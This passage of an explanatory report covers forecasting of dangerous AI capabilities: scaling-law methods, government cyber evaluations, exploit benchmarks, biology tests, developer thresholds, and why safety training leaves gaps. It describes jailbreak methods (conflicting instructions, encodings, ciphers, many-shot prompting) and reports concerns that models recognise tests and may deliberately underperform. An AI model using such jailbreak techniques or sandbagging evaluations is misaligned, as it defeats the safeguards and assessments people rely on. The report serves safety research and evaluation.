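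Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely results on each question tracked training computation in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers looked only at the probability of the right answer. That share fell to 40 per cent when they compared this probability with those of the wrong options. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The other tests showed similar patterns.

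The Brier score, which had smoothed away some of the jumps in the earlier dispute over metrics, did not make forecasting easier here. It uses the probabilities after the comparison with wrong options, and that comparison makes forecasts less accurate. A smooth curve can therefore still be hard to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well, which might restore some of the lost accuracy.

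Tests for dangerous knowledge often use multiple-choice questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers biology, chemistry and computer security, among the common tests.

### Forecasts from models that already exist

Few developers publish more than three to five sizes of the same model, which leaves few points for fitting a curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 public models from 21 families. The families differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of computation, so the models don't fall on one line when plotted against computation. Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring ability directly.

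They collected each model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and looked for a few underlying quantities that would account for most of the differences. Three were enough to explain about 97 per cent of the variation, and one general ability alone explained nearly 80 per cent. They then used two relations:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \text{score}_m \approx \sigma(w \cdot S_m + c)$$

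*S* stands for the three underlying abilities of model *m*, and *C* for its training computation. The constants *θ* and *ν* are specific to the model's family *f* and describe how efficiently that family turns computation into ability. In the second relation, *σ* is an S-shaped function. The weights *w* and the constant *c* depend on the task but not on the family, so models from different companies can share one curve.

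In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² operations and forecast the scores of 30 models above that limit. They tried it on four tasks from the original list of emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that because too many of the smaller models were already nearly perfect. The mean squared error was much lower than when they forecast from computation alone. They also published their formulas in advance and later checked them on 20 new models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts were again accurate. In a separate test, they used data from weaker models only to forecast how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. Programming scores mattered most in that forecast, which suggests that ordinary coding tests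 may give some warning of what an agent could do in an attack.

These results are good, but the second relation starts from the new model's scores on standard tests, which a developer would have to forecast if the model doesn't exist yet. The method is more useful once a model is partly or fully trained, when cheap tests can indicate how it would do on expensive ones. It also needs at least a few existing models that do slightly better than chance at the task. Training a model specially for biology might raise its dangerous abilities much more than its general scores.

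In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) forecast the best result that people are likely to get from a given amount of computation, rather than the typical result. The best result is more relevant to misuse, because an attacker can choose the best available version of a model. Using about 7,000 models, most of which others had already tested, they drew a curve for each test, below which 98 per cent of models should fall. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve is at 54 per cent for hard mathematics problems and 42 per cent for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

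Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curves to older models and checked them on newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics the ceiling kept rising, so later models could reach higher scores with the same amount of computation. The comparison covered only the range of computation that old and new models shared, so it is evidence that the curves hold over time but not that they extend to larger models. Knowing the computation also improved predictions only modestly, with an average error of 2.2 points compared with 3.6 for a baseline that assigned every model the same ceiling.

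### Abilities that no small model shows

A developer worried about a new danger may have no model that performs above chance. For this case, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning a model on a task lets it rise above chance at a higher loss, and so at a smaller scale, than ordinary prompting does. The more examples it trains on, the earlier the rise comes. They described the score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

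$$\text{score} = B + A\,\max\big(E(n) - L,\; 0\big) \qquad\qquad E(n) = p\,(\log n)^{q} + r$$

*B* is the score before the bend, *A* is the slope after it, and *E* is the loss at which the bend occurs. *E* depends on *n*, the number of fine-tuning examples, through the fitted constants *p*, *q* and *r*. Snell and colleagues took snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model at different points in its training and fine-tuned each one on different amounts of data to measure how the bend moved as *n* shrank. They then extended the trend down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which a model would gain the ability without fine-tuning.

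They checked the forecasts on four tests against larger models of the same series, and all four came within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the later snapshots from the fit to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, they could forecast the rise from models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show it. The factor was 3.9 on mathematical word problems, 2.3 on a grammar test and 1.9 on a common-sense test. One of the forecasts on the word problems narrowly failed, though an earlier one succeeded.

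Even a 0.1 error in loss can correspond to a large difference in scale. Snell and colleagues also forecast when Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming test. Even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16 per cent of them. They estimated that the threshold was about 0.15 below that model's loss, which they converted to a model size of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast because Meta had not trained a larger model in the series.

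Forecasts reach much further for abilities that small models already show. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had forecast a model's performance from models that used a thousandth of the computation. Snell and colleagues' own method, for abilities that small models don't yet show, can forecast across only a two- to fourfold difference in computation, and it requires suitable examples for fine-tuning. For biological weapons, a developer would have to collect dangerous answers and train small models to give them, or find a harmless task similar enough to stand in. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

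### Forecasts during training

Early results from a training run can help to forecast the rest. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on 9,504 records of how scores had changed while other models trained. For a new model, the network takes the scores from the first 20 per cent of training and forecasts the remainder. It also takes the model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens, because two models can have the same average loss even if one has improved a little at everything and the other has become much better at code and worse at poetry.

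Across 66 tests, the network's forecasts were wrong by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curve, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve an advantage by supplying it with the true future loss. On families of models that neither method had seen, the curve's errors were around four times as large as on familiar ones, while the network's errors grew much less. The network's uncertainty ranges were also fairly well calibrated, with its 80 per cent interval containing the true score 77.6 per cent of the time.

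Most of these models were small, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and their scores often changed little. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the training records would have given an error of only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. The longest forecasts covered only a fivefold increase in computation, from the first fifth of a run to its end. Such a forecast could still give a developer weeks of warning on a run that lasts months. But the network learned from past curves, and it isn't clear that it would predict a sharp rise unlike any of them.

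### What people can get from a model after testing

A forecast can correctly predict a model's score at release and still underestimate what the model will do a year later, as people find better tools, prompts and other ways to elicit its capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones. It also warns that attackers could combine two models, using one for ideas and the other for details, to do a job that neither could do alone.

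Snell and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make a large difference. Some of their model snapshots scored no better than chance with an ordinary prompt but well above it after training on the task. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that those models lacked the ability. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap depends on the subject. On a test that mostly measured knowledge, base models were already close to the best that anyone had achieved with the same computation, but they were well below it on mathematics and following instructions.

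*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) gives an example of extra computation at the time of use. Amin used published results for 34 models to fit a line that predicts a model's score on GPQA, a science test, from its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran at its highest computation setting instead of the standard one, with the same parameters, its GPQA score rose by 7.8 points relative to the line. The predicted score rises by 0.513 points for each point on the coding test, so the GPQA score itself must have risen by at least 7.8 points unless the coding score fell. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model and from scores that Amin collected rather than measured. OpenAI provided both settings, so a careful tester could have tried the higher one before release, but a tester cannot try tools that nobody has built yet.

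A sound test before release therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but not on the harm it would cause. For example, in a study of whether novices can carry out laboratory work with a model's help, the organisers supply the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find.

### Tests without safeguards, buffers and intervals

Developers can tighten the lower bound on a model's abilities by testing a version that doesn't refuse. If a model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it is able to answer, and a later jailbreak could reveal that it is. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to distinguish refusals from real limits on ability, and most of its guidance concerns the risk a model would pose before developers add safeguards.

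Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework all used this approach when the Forum described them in April 2025. Each named in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Tests then showed whether a model had reached one of these thresholds. Some frameworks set out the safeguards a model at the threshold would need, while others called for a second assessment with the safeguards in place.

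Tests and forecasts can both underestimate a model's capabilities, so waiting to act until a model reaches the threshold is risky. A safety buffer is a margin below the threshold, and the developer starts deeper tests or prepares safeguards when a model enters it. Its size should depend on how often the developer tests and how much it expects elicitation to improve. Suppose the developer runs full tests whenever training computation doubles, and expects better elicitation to be worth another doubling before the next test. By then, a model could be as capable as one trained with four times the computation of the last model tested. The buffer must therefore start at the capability level that a model reaches with a quarter of the computation needed to reach the threshold.

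That requirement is hard to meet, because on two of the four tests that Snell and colleagues used, their method gave warning over only about a twofold increase, which would leave almost no allowance for elicitation. A buffer based on scores is also weaker if the ability appears suddenly, since a model just below the threshold may score no better than one far below it. Developers can partly avoid this problem by giving credit for partial success or by testing the separate skills a dangerous task requires, and the Forum reports that some had begun to try both.

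Developers also vary how often they test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some let a model skip the full assessment if its training used less than a set amount of computation, unless it has specialised training in a field such as biology. Some run lightweight tests throughout training and investigate if scores jump. Unexpectedly low scores may also need investigating, because the test could be faulty or the model could be deliberately underperforming. Automated comparisons with earlier models take days, while tests for specific dangerous skills can take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. The Forum conceded that nobody could yet reliably predict how a gain on a benchmark would affect real-world ability.

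How early a developer needs to test for a dangerous capability depends on the threat. People with few resources usually can't misuse a model until it is widely available, so tests for that risk can often wait until shortly before release. If a well-equipped state might steal the parameters during training, the developer has to test much earlier. After release, a company that keeps the model on its own computers can test it again when better tools appear, and add safeguards or withdraw it. This works best for risks that build up gradually, since a single severe attack could come before the next test. With an open-weight model, a later test may reveal a danger that the developer can no longer do much about.

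## How cyber and biology capabilities grew at the frontier

Developers and governments test new models most closely for their potential misuse in cyberattacks and biological weapons. Results from 2025 and 2026 help check whether dangerous abilities appear suddenly, without warning or without anyone intending them. In April 2026, one model showed a clear jump in cyber ability, mostly in a single skill. Biological capabilities seem to have grown more gradually, though the biology tests resemble the real task less closely than the cyber tests do.

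### Longer and longer tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures cyber ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. Each task asks a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI uses a model's success rates across the tasks to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

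If this length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown from *h*₀ to

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{\,t/d}$$

In November 2025, AISI estimated *d* at 8 months, which makes the tasks 2.8 times longer each year. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which makes them 5.9 times longer each year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially outperformed both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It doesn't offer the curve as a forecast, and anyone who had used it as one would have underestimated progress twice in six months.

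The models could already do short tasks, so steady doubling is not the kind of emergence that Wei and colleagues described. It is also easy to extrapolate as long as the doubling time stays the same, but here it changed.

AISI had too few hard tasks to measure how far the two models exceeded the trend. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones. When it lifted the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth task every time too, and success rates became so high that AISI could no longer calculate a task length. Attackers have no reason to keep to such a limit, so the figures measured under it understate what the models can do.

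The overall speed of progress is better established than the size of the latest jump. In AISI's data from before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the software tests of METR, a research non-profit. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

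### A complete attack on a simulated network

Real attacks combine many skills, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network mentioned earlier. The model has to explore the network and gain full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the attack, finishing 3 of its 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

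The average rose by six steps, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten, a difference typical of all-or-nothing scoring. Success on one step also seems to have been correlated with success on the others. The three complete attempts account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps, not much further than Opus 4.6 usually got. Perhaps a few difficult steps near the middle stopped most attempts, and the model could usually finish once it got past them.

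AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a later snapshot) of Mythos Preview. It finished 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But the newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that focuses on industrial control systems and that no model had completed before. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck on the ordinary computers in that network, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. A developer or government that tested only the earlier checkpoint would have underestimated the model that Anthropic's partners received.

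These simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones because nobody is defending them and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can by itself attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger budget might get further.

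### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many kinds of test into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability that rose fairly steadily over the same period. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies a modified version of the method to about fifteen cyber tests. On this narrower index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the uncertainty is large, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

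A forecaster who followed only general progress would therefore have missed a jump in cyber ability, while one who followed cyber tests would have expected roughly this level in about November 2026 instead of April. An ability arriving seven months early is much less surprising than one that no trend predicted, but seven months is a long time to be without the right safeguards.

Most of the cyber tests in the index measure exploit development. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw to do something the attacker wants, such as running a program on someone else's computer. An attacker generally needs to find a vulnerability and build an exploit for it. The evidence for a jump in capability is much stronger for building exploits than for finding vulnerabilities.

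*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known and repaired flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The test gives partial credit for 16 abilities, from triggering a flaw to running arbitrary code, meaning any code the attacker chooses. Every model could reach or trigger the flaws. Only Opus 4.6 and later models made progress inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from a flaw, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the same tools, although one did for 2 flaws with a proprietary set of tools.

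This bears on the dispute about scoring. Partial credit revealed some of the progress that came before complete exploits, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but it did not remove the jump. Cheng and colleagues call the escape from the sandbox a "capability cliff", but they compared successive products that may differ in size, data and training. This comparison cannot show whether the ability appeared abruptly as scale grew or rose quickly through a range in which Anthropic released no model.

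Mythos Preview also did much better than Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, a larger test with 898 flaws. Within two hours, and with standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview built a working exploit for the intended flaw 157 times, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. When exploits of other flaws also counted, the totals were 226 and 36. Anthropic, where Cheng and colleagues work, ran these trials, but outside researchers designed both tests, and the ExploitBench researchers verified the results on their test.

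A third test was less convincing. Mythos Preview stole a simulated $35 million from programs that manage cryptocurrency, about 75 per cent more than the next best model. But the test had only 12 programs, and most of the gap arose because Mythos Preview was the only model to break into all of them.

Epoch AI is less sure that finding flaws became much easier. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. These increases coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to selected partners. However, Anthropic also gave those partners up to 100 million dollars' worth of use, and they might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on an older model. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one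 minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in this work is that it raises fewer false alarms and rates severity more accurately, so people waste less time on its reports.

Bug-finding has continued to improve since then. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports an Anthropic test in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 per cent. A model may remember published flaws from its training text, so rediscovering them is weaker evidence of ability than finding new ones. Some evidence of new discoveries comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures in Mozilla's scans, even though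 earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

If models could already find flaws fairly well, their weakness at developing exploits probably stopped them from completing more attacks. An average across all cyber skills could then understate how much an improvement in that one skill increases the danger.

### A skill Anthropic did not train for

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its cybersecurity abilities. They attributed these abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and added that the same improvements make the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. No earlier example of an unintended ability has such direct consequences for misuse.

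The statement is Anthropic's own account of its training, and outsiders can't check it. It is also narrower than it may sound, because learning to program overlaps with learning to attack software. The ability was unintended, but Anthropic was already tracking cyber skills with its own tests.

The tests were of limited help in predicting the jump. In one, Carlini and colleagues gave the models flaws in Firefox that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had since repaired. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. A month before they published this result, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That description wasn't a prediction about the next model, but a developer who had seen only two successes would have struggled to predict 181.

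A test that graded crashes in open-source software on five levels of severity gave similar results. From roughly 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 produced one crash at the third level and none above it. Mythos Preview took complete control of the program, the highest level, in ten cases.

Some of this ability was available to people without expertise. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. The engineers used a model without the restrictions Anthropic places on ordinary users, and they presumably had some experience with such models. The example still matters for uplift because these engineers probably could not have written the exploit themselves, though a skilled attacker might have. The work was also not especially expensive. A thousand runs on the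 operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and revealed a 27-year-old bug that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

### Biology

AISI first assessed models' biology capabilities by asking them questions. People with a PhD or equivalent professional experience provided the baseline, scoring 38 per cent on the biology questions and 48 per cent on the chemistry questions. Frontier models have since far surpassed the biology baseline and are quickly approaching the chemistry baseline.

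AISI's comparison of models with experts is less alarming than it sounds. Experts know their own field best, so a model with broad knowledge may beat them on a mixed test without matching any of them on their own subject. AISI also counted four or more years in biosecurity policy, which need not involve laboratory work, as equivalent experience. And as AISI points out, answering a question about a virus is very different from being able to grow one.

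Two other kinds of test come closer to practical work. In one, the model writes a protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment), and in the other, it troubleshoots, or works out why an experiment failed. AISI saw considerable progress on these skills over two years of testing. Troubleshooting may matter more for misuse, since someone without training can often find a published protocol but may have nobody to ask when it doesn't work. But a model can pass either test without anyone doing lab work, so only trials with human participants can show whether its advice enables a novice to complete an experiment.

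The newest biology results show no jump like the one in cyber. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, including a version without any biological safeguards, so that refusals could not hide its capabilities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with "mixed changes" compared with earlier models and no distinct step change. The results of OpenAI's own tests were similar, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger thezvi of the company's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model). Scores fell slightly on the easier set of biological tests and rose slightly overall on the harder set.

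Yet SecureBio also found that risk can change even when capability doesn't. It switched off the separate classifiers and asked an early version of the model for help evading screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused such requests under these conditions, but this version rarely did. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have blocked the requests that the early version didn't refuse.

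A flat score is also weaker evidence of unchanged capability than it used to be. thezvi worries that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Neither finding shows that a model deliberately did worse on biology tests.

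Biology capabilities may have grown more slowly than cyber capabilities because feedback takes longer to get. A model can run an exploit, see at once whether it works and try again, and a developer can reward it for code that passes a test. An experiment with living cells may take days and needs someone to carry it out. If so, the gap could narrow as automated laboratories become more common.

### The thresholds developers declared

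OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous cyber abilities, High and Critical. High covers models that could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, and OpenAI first applied it to a model in February 2026. Critical covers models that can independently discover unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still testing. It restricted the networks and tools Astra could reach, strengthened the encryption of its parameters and paused any work on it that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September, the same month it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

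The move from High to Critical in seven months could reflect a gradual rise in capability, since the rating changes only when a threshold is crossed. AISI's published results from May could not fully confirm the Critical rating, because they came from undefended networks and the rating concerns well-protected ones.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry when it released the model on 17 November. It gave the same ratings to GPT-6.2 Sol, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as an efficient model for everyday work. An ability that OpenAI first declared in its most powerful model thus reached a cheaper one in under three months. This fits Cheng and colleagues' prediction in May that models as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

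Anthropic uses different levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of weapon. CB-2 covers help with new kinds that could do far more damage. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past CB-1 but not CB-2. A novice working with a known pathogen needs very different help from an expert team designing a new one, and a model might be useful to the novice long before it could do much for the team.

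### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic first responded to the jump in cyber ability by withholding Mythos Preview from the public. In April 2026 it gave the model only to technology and security companies it had chosen, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Axios also reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI planned to release a similar model only through its existing Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had comparable tools. By June it had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

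The delay also hurt defenders outside the programme. Chris Boehm of Zero Networks, a security company, argued that an ability restricted to 200 organisations barely helps the industry, and that defenders can match the speed of attackers only when everyone can check their own systems. His argument is stronger for finding flaws, which defenders need to do anyway, than for building exploits, although defenders also use exploits to check that a flaw is real.

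In June, Anthropic moved to two levels of access when *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced one underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, whose classifiers passed sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted and went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The substitution makes a real difference because Opus 4.8 succeeded only 16.6 per cent of the time on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, compared with 36.7 per cent for Mythos 5, according to results collected by Epoch AI.

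The classifiers had interrupted fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions on average, but they affected biologists more than most users. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for biology and cut these interruptions by about 85 per cent in testing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. Fable 5 could then explain laboratory results and symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model. Anthropic kept these limits because its assessments found that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious user.

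Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 60 per cent fewer cyber requests and 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. That could be true if the classifiers have become better at recognising harmless requests, but the drop in blocks alone doesn't prove it. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and most biology research. Organisations that need this help can apply to use Mythos 5.2 through a cyber or life sciences verification programme. Business customers can also use a separate security product to scan their code with Mythos 5.2, without joining the cyber programme.

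Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the public and restricted versions are still the same model. The public version retains the ability to build exploits, so someone who gets past its safeguards could obtain help that Anthropic otherwise reserves for organisations it has vetted.

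## Why safety training leaves gaps, and why new abilities add to them

In refusal training, developers reward a model for declining a sample of harmful requests and count on it to decline the many others they did not include. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as two reasons why it often fails to do so. (This is a different Wei from the one who defined emergent abilities.) Mismatched generalisation matters most for very large models, because it means that even a harmless new ability can open a way past the safeguards.

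### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can make them conflict by adding an innocent-looking instruction that is hard to follow while refusing. Suppose the bookshop that trained its chatbot to keep the endings of novels secret also trained it to sort lists however customers like. If a customer asks for a list of a detective novel's characters, guiltiest first, the chatbot can't sort the list as asked without revealing the culprit.

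Pre-training makes the problem worse. In ordinary text, writers who willingly start answering a question rarely stop to refuse, so a model trained on that text is unlikely to refuse once it has started to comply.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested this explanation by changing the wording of their jailbreaks. With one jailbreak, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 7 of 32 requests, but to only 2 when they replaced the part meant to create the conflict with a neutral greeting. With another, the number of harmful answers fell from 8 to 0 when they reversed the jailbreak's instructions. The numbers are small, but both results fit the explanation.

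They also argued that the conflict is built into the training method. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 was based, the quantity that training maximised was roughly

$$\text{reward} - \beta \times (\text{change from the earlier model}) - \gamma \times (\text{pre-training loss})$$

where *β* and *γ* set how much each penalty counts. The reward covers refusals, but the other two terms penalise the model for moving too far from what it learned before. Training therefore trades some safety for fluency, and a larger model trained in the same way faces the same trade. This is a good reason to doubt that scale alone will solve the problem. It doesn't prove that the problem is permanent, since a developer can change the method or give refusals more weight, at the risk of a model that also refuses harmless requests.

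### Abilities that safety training did not reach

Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand harmful requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. If the bookshop used only English questions to train its chatbot not to reveal the murderer's name, a customer might still get the name by asking in Welsh.

The main example in *Jailbroken* uses a standard encoding for representing data as ordinary characters, which GPT-4 had apparently learned to read during pre-training. Asked directly, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 1 of the 32 requests, but the most effective version of the encoding jailbreak got harmful answers to 11. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only one harmful answer with the encoding, and 29 of its replies were too confused to classify. It couldn't follow a harmless encoded request either, so its lack of ability protected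 it. A developer who had tested this jailbreak on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have learned almost nothing about how GPT-4 would respond.

GPT-4's ability to read encoded text, harmless in itself, gave users access to whatever else the model could do. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt expected more such vulnerabilities as models learned to read more kinds of text. They noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in a simple letter-substitution cipher and guessed that its successor might. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 carry out research tasks under a jailbreak based on that cipher, and the model lost only 1.7 per cent of its score.

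Scale also made some jailbreaks less effective. A popular role-play jailbreak worked on 31 of the 32 requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 24 with GPT-4, and another fell from 31 to 16. GPT-4 was harder to jailbreak in plain English, but more vulnerable to jailbreaks that used text the smaller model could not read. Neither model was safe against an attacker with several techniques to choose from, since at least one of the jailbreaks worked on each model for every one of the 32 requests. On 317 further requests, at least one of the three best jailbreaks worked 96 per cent of the time with GPT-4 and 99 per cent with Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

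Claude v1.3 also shows the limits of patching one weakness at a time. Anthropic seems to have trained it against harmful role play. It resisted every jailbreak of that type, and even refused a harmless request presented in the same way, but the other jailbreak techniques still worked.

These models are now several generations old, and their developers did not publish the safety training data, so outsiders could not directly check which inputs it missed. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis, and proposes refining them by looking at the kinds of language each training stage covers.

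Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. A classifier that can't read an encoding can't recognise a harmful request written in it. It could block everything it can't read, which would be crude but might work if few legitimate users needed the encoding. Blocking is harder when the text has an ordinary meaning that a small model can read and a second meaning that only a large model can detect.

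### Learning from many examples

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given a dozen English words with their French translations will translate the next one. How much a model can learn this way depends partly on its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. At the start of 2023, context windows held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models could take in a million tokens or more.

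*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) showed that the longer context window had also created a weakness. A model given hundreds of examples in its prompt of an assistant giving harmful answers tended to continue the pattern despite its safety training. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B were also vulnerable. If the examples were varied enough, they did not have to be on the same subject as the final request, so an attacker did not need to know any of the dangerous material in advance.

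The effect followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

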